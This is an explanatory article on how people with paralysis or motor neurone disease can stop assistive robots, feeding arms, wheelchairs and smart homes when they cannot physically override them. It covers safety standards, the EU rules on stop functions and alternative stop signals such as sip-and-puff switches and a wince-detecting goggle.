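# Safety for people who cannot physically override their assistive robot or smart home

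## Who cannot override an assistive machine, and what an override is

Assistive machines do physical work for disabled people, such as lifting food to the mouth, fetching a drink from another room, carrying a person along a pavement or opening a front door. Designers of powerful machines normally assume that, as a last resort, someone within reach can push the machine away, unplug it or hit a stop button. Many of the people who would gain most from assistive machines cannot do any of these things.

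Jonathan Ko is one of the people who cannot physically override an assistive machine. He has a spinal cord injury at the second vertebra of the neck and depends on others to eat. In 2024 a robot arm fed him ten meals over five days in his own home, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). Ko was also a community researcher on the project, meaning a disabled member of the research team, not only a test subject. After he picks a bite on a screen, the arm spears it, a camera near the fork locates his face, and the fork moves in a straight line to his mouth. In some lighting the camera located his face so unreliably that he would not let the arm approach by itself. He did not want it "nearing my eyes", as Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*.

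An override is any act by which a person stops, corrects or takes over from a machine that is acting on its own. Shoving the arm aside and pressing pause are both overrides. Ko can press pause because he has an access method, which is the way a person with limited movement operates devices. His is a mouth joystick; other people use a head switch, an eye tracker or their voice. A stop signal is anything the user does, through any access method, to make the machine stop. People with working hands can also stop a machine by hand, without any equipment. Ko could send a stop signal only through what someone had set up for him, which was the on-screen controls and a button that the researchers placed near him before each meal.

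### The people

The largest group of likely users has damage to the spinal cord in the neck. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Global, regional, and national burden of spinal cord lesion at neck level*, put their number at 7.42 million worldwide in 2021, up from 5.21 million in 1990. Some of them can still use their hands, since the count includes incomplete lesions, where some signals still pass the damaged stretch. In the United States, about 305,000 people live with a spinal cord injury caused by an accident or violence, according to the National SCI Statistical Center's *Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury Facts and Figures at a Glance* (2024). Of the injuries since 2015, 12.3% left the person with complete tetraplegia (paralysis involving all four limbs) and 47.4% with incomplete tetraplegia, so about one neck injury in five was complete. Applying that ratio to the world total gives about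 1.5 million people, but this is a weak guess because the ratio comes from new traumatic injuries in one rich country, while the world total includes survivors of every cause.

Motor neurone disease, whose best-known form is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles. *Comparative analysis of trends in the burden of motor neuron disease* estimates that it affected 272,732 people worldwide in 2021, including 40,495 in the United States. Muscular dystrophy weakens the muscles themselves. *Examining the emotional impact and financial strain on caregivers* reports that it affects 3.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, counting both mild and severe forms. In the Duchenne form, children start to use a wheelchair and lose arm function at around age ten. *Design requirements of upper extremity supports for daily use* reports that life expectancy has risen from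 about 14 years in 1960 to over 39. A person with Duchenne may therefore now live for decades with very weak arms.

Locked-in syndrome is much rarer, at about 0.8 per 100,000 people in Western Europe according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, and is the hardest condition to design a stop signal for. People with the classical form are conscious and think clearly but can move only their eyes. People with the incomplete form can also make some other movements, while those with the total form cannot move even their eyes. *Boosting brain–computer interfaces with functional electrical stimulation* describes how a person with a progressive disease such as ALS may pass through these stages, whereas a person locked in by a stroke usually remains stable or improves.

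All these figures count diagnoses, which are a poor guide to whether someone can press a button. Two participants in the trials by Nanavati and colleagues had injuries at the third neck vertebra, but one ran the feeding robot by voice and the other by touching a phone. A functional test is a better guide. Grice and Kemp (2018), in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, studied people who scored nine points or fewer with each arm on a standard clinical test of reaching and grasping. Someone with that score typically cannot lift either hand against gravity, and so cannot reach a button on a robot.

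Ability also changes from one day to the next. Ko cannot sit up on consecutive days, so he alternates between his wheelchair and his bed, and a button placed for the chair is in the wrong place for the bed. Henry Evans, a non-speaking man with tetraplegia who has helped to develop assistive robots since 2011, has spasms. When Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues offered him a head-worn controller, he proposed mounting the sensor on a chin strap, partly because a strap would stay in place during a spasm (*Independence in the Home*, 2023). *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) reports that the access methods available to people with motor impairments carry little information, pick up noise and tire the user. A stop signal that works in the morning may therefore fail by the evening, and with a progressive illness it may fail permanently within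 the life of the machine.

### The machines, and where AI comes in

Feeding robots are the simplest of the arms. Nanavati and colleagues list two commercial models, Obi at about $8,600 and Neater Eater at about $6,500. Both stand on a table and move by themselves, but neither can detect the food or the user's face. The Washington robot, a research prototype with about $50,000 of hardware, detects both. One AI model outlines the piece of food the user has pointed to, a learned policy chooses how to spear it, and a detector locates the face. This lets the robot handle ordinary meals in ordinary rooms, but it also introduces a new kind of error, since the robot can misjudge where the mouth is. At one meal, reflections from Ko's forehead produced false face detections, so he had a caregiver put a cap on his head.

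Wheelchair-mounted arms pick things up for the person in the chair. They are weak (the commercial iARM lifts only 1.5 kg, according to *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026)) and slow to use, because the usual joystick moves them along one axis at a time. Language models could make them faster to use by letting people speak their requests. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model turns a spoken request into a structured command, a fixed set of rules accepts or rejects the command, and a learned policy then moves the arm. The prototype has a separate spoken stop because the arm moves towards the body of a user who often cannot physically intervene. Only members of the lab have tried it so far, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review in November 2026.

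Mobile robots drive around the home under their own power. Stretch, which has a wheeled base and a single arm, costs roughly $25,000 and is still mainly a research tool, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Researchers Learn Much From In-Home Test of Adaptive Robot Interface*. Evans steered one around his house with head movements. An AI object detector found the object he wanted to grasp and lined up the gripper, while he controlled the rest. This is a simple form of shared control, in which the user's commands and the machine's decisions together determine the movement. A mobile robot can do useful work with much less AI. Grice and Kemp had 15 people with profound motor deficits drive a two-armed robot in Atlanta over the internet, with only low-level automation, and 12 completed a simulated self-care task.

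A powered wheelchair carries its user, so a fault in the chair moves the person. Researchers have built "smart" versions that avoid obstacles for people who cannot safely drive a standard chair. Exoskeletons are motorised frames that a person wears to move or support the limbs. Even a strong person cannot step away from one strapped to their legs. The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers, and iTeh's summary of the standard places exoskeletons among the physical assistants.

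In an automated home, motors and controllers operate the doors, lights, heating and blinds. A resident who controls them through a voice assistant depends on speech recognition to open the front door.

In most of these systems the user still starts each action, but some researchers want to remove that step. *Control Without Control* (2026) examines assistive robots that decide when and how to act, and how a user can keep a sense of control over them. Explicit commands are tiring, but a user who has just given one knows that the arm is about to move. When the robot starts on its own, the user has less warning and so less time to object.

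### Ways of stopping

An emergency stop is a dedicated control, separate from normal operation, that halts the machine in an emergency. Many research robots have a run-stop, which works similarly but need not meet the industrial standards for emergency stops, as Grice, Lee and colleagues explain in *The Wouse*. A protective stop requires no action from the user, because the machine starts an orderly halt itself when a sensor or a check detects a danger.

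*AVD* (2026), a design for a powered wheelchair that a remote operator can also drive, ranks the chair's controls by authority. The emergency stop ranks highest, and its button is within reach of the occupant or an attendant. The sensors rank second. They can trigger a protective stop, for instance when an obstacle is less than 50 cm ahead, but can never start or steer the chair. The occupant's joystick ranks third, above the remote operator, whose commands it cuts off immediately. The button and the joystick are both overrides, but the occupant may be unable to make the movements they require.

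A machine can still be dangerous after it stops. A safe state is a condition in which the machine presents no impending hazard, and a wheelchair stopped in the middle of a road is not in one. Cutting the power does not always help either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state of a two-legged factory robot as standing still in balance, because without power it would collapse. Run-stops also differ between robots. Some cut all power, some lock the brakes, and some let the arm float so that a person can push it aside, which is of little use to someone who cannot push.

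### How an override disappears

The clearest case is a person who cannot make the movement needed to press a stop button. The Stretch robot's run-stop button is on its head, where a researcher or caregiver can press it for the user. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a user steered the robot with electrical signals from the muscles, and a control error brought the arm into contact with the user's torso. Nobody was hurt, and limits on the motor current would have stopped a joint that met too much resistance. Evans can turn and nod his head and bend his left thumb far enough to click a mouse, so any stop signal he gives has to use one of those movements.

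A person can also lose the ability to override a machine while their physical abilities stay the same, because the task occupies their access method. People who control the feeding robot by voice or mouth joystick cannot give commands while they chew or talk. Nanavati and colleagues saw this in the meal times. The four participants who used touch or a stylus took a median of 60 to 75 seconds per bite, while Ko, who used a mouth joystick, took 101 and the voice user took 146, although that last figure partly reflects an earlier, slower version of the robot. The same limit applies to stop commands. In one of Xiao and Cossovich's example requests, the arm brings up a cup for the user to drink from, and the stop command is spoken. The user can halt the cup on its way, but cannot say the command with a mouthful of water. Head control has the same weakness during a shave, when the head has to keep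 still.

The machine can also get in the way of the user's controls. Grice and colleagues, who later proposed a wince as a stop signal, pointed out that an arm working at the face can hide the screen from the user and hide the user's head from the camera that tracks it. The user then can't command the arm when it is closest to their eyes and mouth. At Ko's table, the arm had to share the space around his head with the joystick, the laptop and the stop button, and he compared the fork's route between them to threading a needle. Sometimes he had people move the joystick or the laptop to give the arm more room, which can also take his controls further away from him. On one participant's phone, full-screen pop-ups kept covering the controls of the feeding app.

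These causes need different fixes, and several can occur at once. A larger or lighter button helps someone with a weak hand but not a voice user who is chewing. Just after the fork delivers a bite, Ko's mouth is full and the arm is in front of his face, so he may be unable to give a stop signal that he gave easily a minute earlier.

Until now, people who cannot override a machine themselves have usually relied on another person to do it. In the campus trials of the feeding robot, one researcher watched the software and could shut it down. Grice and colleagues observed that many research projects never needed a stop the user could reach because they had trained observers like this. At home the arrangement persists in a milder form. An occupational therapist rated Ko's independence at meals as having risen from "dependent" to "supervision", a level at which a caregiver remains on standby. But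 much of the appeal of these machines is that users can do without the caregiver for a while. Ko imagined eating at his desk, a bite every half hour, without making anyone wait for him. Evans told Carnegie Mellon University that he would be happy to have the robot "stand next to me all day" to scratch itches. If they are to be alone with the machine for hours, something must replace the person who can stop it.

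## How safety standards count on the user's ability to escape or stop

Engineers normally follow safety standards to decide how much protection a machine needs. Committees from industry, research and government write them, and product safety laws refer to them. Under ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard for machinery, a person's chance of getting out of the way lowers the estimated risk. Ko cannot get out of the way, so a feeding arm that is safe enough for a person who can lean back may need stronger protection for him. Whether anyone is required to provide it depends on which standard covers the arm.

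### Design first, instructions last

ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery — General principles for design — Risk assessment and risk reduction* (October 2025), sets a fixed order for reducing risk. Designers first remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, for example by limiting the force, weight or speed of moving parts. If that is not enough, they add protective measures such as guards, or sensors that trigger a stop. They then use instructions and warnings to describe any remaining risk. Design changes come first because they last, whereas even good guards can fail, people bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions.

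*Safety requirements for industrial and service robots*, a set of slides by Jacobs from the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, applies the three steps to a robot arm that could crush someone. The designer fits low-power motors, then limits the arm's force in the control system, then puts up a sign telling people to keep away. A user who cannot move benefits from the motors and the force limit as much as anyone does, but cannot obey the sign. A caregiver could act on it instead, but ISO tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on training or organisation, and a caregiver on standby is such a measure.

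ISO 12100 treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which designers use alongside others. By definition, a single human action triggers it. The definition doesn't specify which action, so pressing a head switch could qualify as well as pressing a red button, but it assumes that someone present can perform the action.

The draft's references to disability and limited ability are inconsistent. Designers have to consider use by people with limited physical abilities, such as reduced strength, when they define what a machine is for, and they have to account for limits that come from disability or age when they estimate a risk. Both rules should lead the designer of a feeding robot to assume a user who cannot pull away. But the draft also lists the "behaviour of certain persons (e.g. children, disabled persons)" among its examples of unintended behaviour and foreseeable misuse. This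 treats the disabled person as a source of risk, although in Ko's case the risk comes from the arm.

### The risk graph

Many protective measures, including force limits and protective stops, work through the machine's control system. To determine how reliable that part of the control system must be, designers use another standard, ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023). It grades reliability in performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). An annex contains a risk graph, a small decision tree for finding the level a given safety function needs.

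The tree has three branching points, which the German safety equipment maker Pilz describes in Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*. Severity is slight if the injury would normally heal, and serious if it would normally be irreversible or fatal. Exposure is either seldom or short, or else frequent or long. Avoidance is either "possible under specific conditions" or "scarcely possible". The eight combinations lead to these levels:

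| Possible injury | Exposure | Level if avoidance is possible | Level if avoidance is scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

In every row, the required level is one step higher if the user cannot avoid the hazard. Suppose a feeding robot's fork could strike the user's eye. The injury could be permanent, so it is serious. The fork approaches the face every minute or two throughout a meal, so exposure is frequent. The force limit or protective stop that guards against the strike needs level d if the user can turn away or knock the fork aside, and level e if the user can do neither.

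The 2023 edition also gives designers a clearer method than earlier editions did for judging whether a person could avoid a hazard. Designers grade five factors: whether specialists or lay people use the machine, how fast the hazardous part moves, whether a person could physically avoid it, whether the person could notice it coming, and how complex the operation is. Each factor gets an A or a B, and speed, physical avoidance and noticing can also get a C. According to Pilz, avoidance is rated "scarcely possible" if there is one C or three Bs. If there are two Bs, the designer decides.

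A feeding robot might be slow and simple to use, with a fork the user can see. The user is a lay person, which gives one B. If the user could get clear in at least half of cases, physical avoidance gets an A, and avoidance is judged possible. If the user has a weak neck and could get clear less than half the time, physical avoidance gets a B too, and the designer has to decide whether avoidance is possible. If the user cannot move away at all, physical avoidance is "impossible" and gets a C, so avoidance is judged not possible whatever the other grades are.

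Grading a paralysed user this way is an inference. Neither Pilz nor *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, discusses such a user. DGUV describes the factor as avoidance "in terms of physical space", which could support a narrower reading where a designer checks only whether there is room to step back. ISO 12100 favours the broader reading, because it lists "reflex, agility, possibility of escape" among the human abilities that affect avoidance. The broader reading also fits the purpose better, because a clear floor behind the wheelchair does not help someone who cannot move the chair in time.

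A manufacturer can still end up at a lower level, because the annex with the risk graph is only guidance and a standard for a particular kind of machine can set its own levels, which then take precedence. DGUV explains that the graph also treats the dangerous event as certain to happen, but a designer who can justify a low probability may reduce the result by one level. That would cancel the step that the user's paralysis added. The 2023 edition requires the designer to document the reasons but no longer explains how to estimate the probability. A lack of recorded accidents would be a poor reason for assistive robots, which have few users so far, and the ISO 12100 draft warns designers against treating it as evidence of low risk.

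### What the levels require

Each level corresponds to an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when someone needs it, for example a force limiter that no longer limits force. Nobody is hurt unless the arm also pushes too hard before anyone finds the fault. These are the upper limits in ISO 13849-1, with the same figures converted to years of continuous running:

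| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Average time between failures, more than |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The limit for level e is therefore ten times stricter than the limit for level d. The difference is small for a single robot but adds up across many. If 10,000 feeding robots each ran for two hours a day, they would run for 7.3 million hours a year. At the limit for level d, about seven of them would lose the safety function in a year. At the limit for level e, fewer than one would. Rates this low are calculated because a trial with users could never run long enough to observe them.

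Designers reach the higher levels largely by duplicating parts. In the simplest design that Jacobs describes, one channel runs from the sensor through the controller to the motor, and a single failure can lead to an accident. A two-channel design duplicates that whole route, so one channel can still stop the machine when the other fails. The most demanding design also protects against hidden faults that build up over time and against a single cause that disables both channels. That last protection is difficult for robots that rely on cameras, because the reflections that produced false face detections at Ko's table could mislead two identical cameras at once.

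Performance levels also describe only how reliably the equipment responds once a signal arrives. An emergency stop can meet level e and still be useless to a person who cannot reach the button, because its failure rate does not include the times when nobody presses it. Raising the required level therefore helps a paralysed user most when it applies to functions that work without the user, such as force limits and protective stops.

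The other limitation is that the hardware figures don't cover mistakes made by AI. A face detector can mistake a reflection for a mouth while running as its developers built it. ISO 13849-1 has rules for developing safety-related software, but DGUV notes that the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. So designers should be most reluctant to build a safety function on a learned model when the user needs that function to be most reliable. They can let the AI aim the fork and use simpler parts, whose reliability they can calculate, to limit the force.

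### The standard for personal care robots

ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, applies to robots that improve their users' quality of life "irrespective of age or capability". It excludes robots that are medical devices, although according to a note, the same safety principles can be useful for them.

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) defines the operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot and to change its settings. It defines the user as either the operator or the person who benefits from the robot's service. One person can be both, as Evans was when he steered a robot around his own house. But the definitions also allow for a user who receives the service and has no part in stopping the robot. For example, a member of staff in a care home might start a feeding robot for a resident. If the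 member of staff then goes to the next room, the person designated to stop the robot is no longer with the resident.

The 2014 standard requires designers, when identifying hazards, to give particular consideration to users' different physical conditions and to the possibility that the robot makes wrong decisions by itself. Other passages assume that users have ordinary strength. For assistive robots that are not fastened to the person, such as powered walking aids, a note explains that the person can freely hold or release the robot to control or stop it, but someone whose hand cramps around the handle cannot let go to stop it.

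ISO also acknowledged that, in 2014, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot could strike a person before causing pain or injury. It suggested that future editions might include fuller figures for different groups, such as children, elderly people and pregnant women. It did not mention people with paralysis, who may have reduced sensation or fragile bones and may not feel an injury as it happens.

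Jacobs lists the minimum reliability levels that an early draft of the standard proposed for two kinds of stop on robots that carry people: the emergency stop, which a person triggers, and the protective stop, which the machine triggers itself. For a small, slow vehicle on which one person stands, the emergency stop needed level d and the protective stop only level c. For everything larger, faster or fully autonomous, including vehicles with a seat, the emergency stop stayed at d but the protective stop rose to e, so the machine's own stop had to be more reliable than the passenger's. Jacobs explains the difference by how much harm each type of robot could do and doesn't mention what passengers can do for themselves, but the result suits a passenger who cannot press anything. The draft also required level e for avoiding collisions, although a footnote acknowledged that sensors might not be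 able to achieve it.

### The revision

A second edition has been in preparation for several years. The draft put to a vote in August 2024, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate clauses on determining severity, probability and the possibility of avoidance. It also has a compulsory annex on how well safety functions must perform, and another annex with a worked example of how to derive the required level. The draft therefore puts the judgement that matters most for a paralysed user, whether they can avoid harm, in the robot's own standard, where a manufacturer is more likely to look than in an optional annex of ISO 13849-1.

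The draft's definitions are less helpful. It introduces the term "low-power wearable robot" for one "that a user can overpower". Whether an exoskeleton qualifies depends on who is wearing it. A device that a healthy tester can hold back may be far too strong for someone with muscular dystrophy, so a manufacturer would have to check that the weakest intended user can overpower it. The draft also removes the 2014 clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. Jacobs had counted autonomous wheelchairs among these robots. Wheelchairs sold as medical devices have their own standards, but a self-driving seat that is not a medical device, such as one an airport might lend to passengers, would no longer have a specific standard.

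As of early December 2026, public listings showed no sign that ISO had replaced the 2014 edition. ISO registered the final draft of the replacement for formal approval in July 2025, and its catalogue still listed that draft in the approval phase in June 2026. ISO is also drafting a standard with requirements common to industrial and service robots. The April 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, describes service robots as usable with people of "any age or ability".

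Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety in a home depends on how the robot and the person affect each other, and that a robot which is safe only around healthy adults is not really a domestic robot. In Lee's view, the revision recognises such hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them. Lee also points out that a committee has to choose whose body and behaviour count as normal, and asks, "Whose gait sets the baseline?" A baseline built on gait may not fit a user who does not walk.

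ISO standards are voluntary, and governments enforce the laws that refer to them, so Lee asks too much of the revision in objecting that it has no means of enforcement. The 2024 draft has a compulsory annex on safety functions and an example method for evaluating braking distance, although the magazine's introduction goes further than Lee and states that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Lee's narrower complaint is stronger, because a braking test on an empty floor would not show what happens when the person in front of the robot cannot step back.

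Lee also argues that the people most affected, especially older adults, have no systematic representation in the groups that write the standard. The ISO 12100 draft lists organisations for people with special needs among the groups that had a chance to take part in drafting it. That chance does not ensure representation, because serving on committees for years takes time and money. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) had earlier identified gaps in the 2014 edition for robots that move among the public and called for a new standard.

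### Medical or not

The exclusion of medical devices matters a great deal for disabled people, because under EU law medical devices include products that the manufacturer intends to alleviate or compensate for an injury or disability. Classification depends on this stated purpose, even if the same person uses both products. A robotic arm sold to paralysed people to replace lost arm function is therefore probably a medical device, while the same arm sold to anyone as a household helper probably is not.

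The boundary between assistive and medical robots is unclear enough that ISO (2019) included advice on it in a guide to applying ISO 13482. It remains unclear in descriptions of the revised standard. An overview of ISO's final draft by iTeh, a standards distributor, lists robotic aids for elderly or disabled people among the standard's applications and medical robots among its exclusions.

Medical manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, which has the same order of safe design, protective measures and information. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and does not separately grade whether a person can avoid the harm. A user's inability to escape should still raise the estimated probability of harm, but ISO 14971 has no fixed rule like the risk graph's that turns this inability into a higher required level. The outcome therefore depends more on how well the manufacturer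 understands the user.

Rehabilitation robots, such as machines that move a patient's legs during therapy, are covered by IEC 80601-2-78, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. Where a device needs an emergency stop, IEC 60601-1 requires that the operator can reach it easily and that the designer can rely on the operator to be close enough and react in time. In a clinic, the operator is usually a therapist. A patient can also be the operator, which makes the requirement harder to meet, because the designer cannot rely on an emergency stop to prevent harm if the patient may not react in time.

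Powered wheelchairs have their own series of standards, in which ISO 7176-14 covers the power and control systems. The driver, who is usually the occupant, also stops the chair. An ordinary chair slows to a halt when the driver lets go of the joystick, so stopping takes less effort than driving. This works well for many people with weak hands, but it fails if a spasm holds the joystick forward.

| Machine or system | Main rules | Who would stop it |
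|---|---|---|
| Personal care robot that is not a medical device | ISO 13482 | The operator, who may not be the person it serves |
| Rehabilitation robot | IEC 80601-2-78 and IEC 60601-1 | The operator, usually a therapist and sometimes the patient |
| Powered wheelchair | ISO 7176-14 | The driver, usually the occupant |
| Machinery sold in the EU | Machinery Regulation | An operator who can reach the stop quickly, or a remote supervisor |
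| High-risk AI in the EU | AI Act, Article 14 | A person with the task of overseeing it |

### The European rules

In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz. Standards get much of their force from such laws. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that takes another approach has to show that that approach is equally safe.

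With some exceptions, the Regulation requires machinery to have emergency stop devices that are clearly visible and quickly accessible. It also requires designers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. Together, these rules are a good argument that a robot for people who cannot use their hands needs a stop that works through their access method. But the Regulation does not say so explicitly, and a button on the robot's body is quickly accessible to a caregiver. For self-driving mobile machines, the Regulation provides for a supervisor who can stop the machine from a distance. Medical devices that are also machines must also meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than the medical rules.

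The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state (Article 14). High-risk systems can include AI that serves as a safety component of a machine or a medical device, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. "Similar procedure" is broad enough to include a sip, a blink or a spoken word. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this duty to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the current date.

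Article 14 refers to people who have been assigned to oversight. Organisations that use high-risk AI must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care company that places a robot in a client's home would therefore have to name someone, who might be in an office. This duty does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a disabled person buys a robot privately, nobody has to appoint an overseer, and the owner may be the only person in the house. The provider must still build in a way to stop the AI. The Act also requires high-risk systems to comply with the EU's accessibility directives, but these mainly cover websites, apps and listed products such as computers, phones and ticket machines, and the list does not include robot arms.

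## Stop signals that do not need a working hand

A person who cannot press a stop button may still be able to sip on a straw, turn their head, blink or say "stop". Each of these can serve as a stop signal, but the machine may fail to detect the signal (a missed stop) or halt when the user gave none (a false stop). A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer stops but causes more false ones, so designers have to judge which error would do more harm.

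Nobody knows how often either mistake happens with commercial controls. SCIRE Project's *Power Wheelchair Driving Controls*, a review for spinal cord injury clinicians, found little research on how well any wheelchair control works, including the ordinary joystick. Advice therefore comes mainly from manufacturers and therapists. Researchers have measured eye, muscle and brain signals more closely, but mostly in laboratories and often with non-disabled participants.

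### Letting go

The simplest stop signal is letting go, which works under hold-to-run control because the machine moves only while the user keeps giving a command. Quantum Rehab's *Digital/Switched Drive Control Options* (2022), a guide from a wheelchair maker, describes a version for someone who can work only one switch. A display highlights the driving directions in turn, the user presses the switch when the direction they want is highlighted, and the chair drives until they release it. If the user faints or slips out of reach of the switch, the chair stops.

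Holding a command takes strength and endurance, though, and some people cannot let go quickly. *Power Wheelchair Non-Joystick Driving Methods Decision Making Tree* (Lange, 2017), a guide by an occupational therapist, describes a control that drives the chair forward while the user presses their head back against a pad. In some people, this pressing raises muscle tone, which makes it harder to stop.

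In latched driving, a wheelchair keeps moving after a single command, so the user does not have to hold the control. An owner's manual from the manufacturer Invacare lists four events that end latched driving: a press of an external stop switch, an emergency stop, the opposite command (reverse, if the chair is driving forward), and the end of a time-out. Invacare presets latching for users who drive by sipping and puffing on a straw, because few people can keep blowing hard for the length of a corridor. The wheelchair supplier can switch it on for other controls.

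A hold-to-run chair stops when the user stops signalling, but a latched chair keeps driving. A user who starts coughing and cannot give the hard sip that means reverse needs another way to stop. Permobil's *Alternative Drive Controls* (2021) therefore tells clinicians that latched sip-and-puff driving requires an emergency stop switch the client can access. Quantum Rehab also recommends one for latched driving with a single switch, and Lange suggests a "kill switch" that responds to a very small movement. The time-out is a weaker protection, because a chair moving at a walking pace of 1.3 metres per second covers 13 metres in ten seconds, which is far enough to reach a kerb.

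Designers can also apply hold-to-run to signals from the body. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, the robot followed its planned route between rooms only while the user held the "forward" gesture. The software treated uncertain signals as rest, so most of them left the robot still. *BCI move* (2025) used a similar approach for children who drove powered chairs with brain signals. A neutral brain state stopped the chair, and there was a separate emergency stop switch.

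### Switches, breath and voice

Stop switches for the chin and cheek are decades old. Grice and colleagues describe a robotic worktable from the 1980s on which one press of a chin switch stopped any movement. The switch was also the main control, so a user who lost contact with it could neither operate the worktable nor stop it. On the French MASTER robot, an occupational therapist placed the stop button wherever the person still had movement, such as at the foot, chin, elbow or shoulder. DeVAR, a desktop robot that took spoken commands, had a "panic switch" near the user's cheek in addition to a spoken "stop".

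Today's wheelchair switches work in four main ways. The descriptions below come from Quantum Rehab, and most of the weaknesses from Lange and Permobil:

| Switch | What triggers it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Pressure | Wear, or a press that is too weak |
| Proximity | Something that conducts electricity, such as a head or hand, coming close | Moisture; a drink or a cat within range; a user who has shifted position |
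| Fibre-optic | A small movement that interrupts a beam of light | Damage to its fragile cable |
| Sip-and-puff | A change of air pressure in a straw | Weak lips or soft palate, or trouble managing saliva |

All four respond almost as soon as the movement reaches them, so most of the delay is the time the user takes to move. A mechanical switch clicks, so the user knows the press worked, and it needs no electricity, unlike proximity and fibre-optic switches. A proximity switch in a headrest suits someone with good head control, but a person who has slumped sideways may be too far away to trigger it.

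Sip-and-puff typically uses four signals: a hard puff for forward, a hard sip for reverse, a soft puff for right and a soft sip for left. Some people have difficulty producing hard and soft breaths reliably. If they try to stop a latched chair with a hard sip but manage only a soft one, the chair may turn left instead. The straw can move with a user who shifts position, which is an advantage over a headrest.

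A spoken stop needs breath, a free mouth and a recogniser that can pick out the word, and it takes at least as long as saying the word. *An Intelligent and Low-Cost Eye-Tracking System for Motorized Wheelchair Control* (2020) notes that voice control is laborious and that background noise can introduce commands the user never gave. Standard recognisers also work poorly with some impaired speech. DeVAR's designers partly avoided the recognition problem by making the robot stop at any loud noise. This let a user stop it with a shout, but accidental noises, such as a dropped saucepan, could also stop it.

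### The wince detector

When feeding or shaving blocks a person's other controls, they may still be able to wince, closing their eyes quickly and tightly. People with quadriplegia often keep voluntary control of the muscles involved. In a 2012 study, Grice and colleagues turned the wince into a stop signal. Henry Evans, who can make this movement, co-wrote the study and had a significant part in the design. People also wince naturally when pain begins, so a user hurt by the robot might stop it without having to remember a command.

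The device, called the wouse (from "wince" and "mouse"), was a pair of safety goggles with the parts of a wireless optical mouse inside one temple. The sensor, which would normally track movement over a desk, tracked the skin beside the eye, which a wince pulls forward. The software discarded very small movements as noise. For each remaining movement, it calculated five numbers: the movement's size and direction, and the count, combined size and average direction of all movements in the previous 250 milliseconds. Winces tended to produce more and larger movements, in a more consistent direction. A classifier trained on labelled examples used the five numbers to decide whether the wearer was wincing. A longer window would have made it slightly more accurate but slower.

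When the classifier detected a wince, the system shut off the motors of a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, as if someone had pressed its run-stop. The computer that read the goggles also sent the robot a regular "heartbeat" message, and the robot beeped and gave warnings if the messages ceased. Grice and colleagues noted that the robot could stop instead. That would have made the heartbeat a watchdog, a safeguard that stops a machine when a regular "all clear" message does not arrive.

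In the first experiment, ten able-bodied people wore the goggles and followed prompts to wince, nod, shake their heads or act out one of six emotions. Each person performed each action 30 times. Only three produced enough skin movement for the researchers to train a classifier, and two produced no usable movement. When the researchers pooled the data from those three, the classifier detected 73 of 90 winces (81%) and mistook 9% of the other actions for winces. When they trained it separately for each person, it detected 80 of the 90, which suggests that such a device should be fitted and trained individually. Looks of joy and disgust caused the most false alarms because both raise the cheeks, so a user might stop the robot accidentally by laughing.

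The 81% detection rate overstates how well the device worked because it leaves out seven of the ten people. If all their winces counted as missed, the rate would be about one in four. The false-alarm figure is also hard to apply to daily life because it is a rate per posed expression, and nobody measured how many such expressions a person makes in an hour with a robot.

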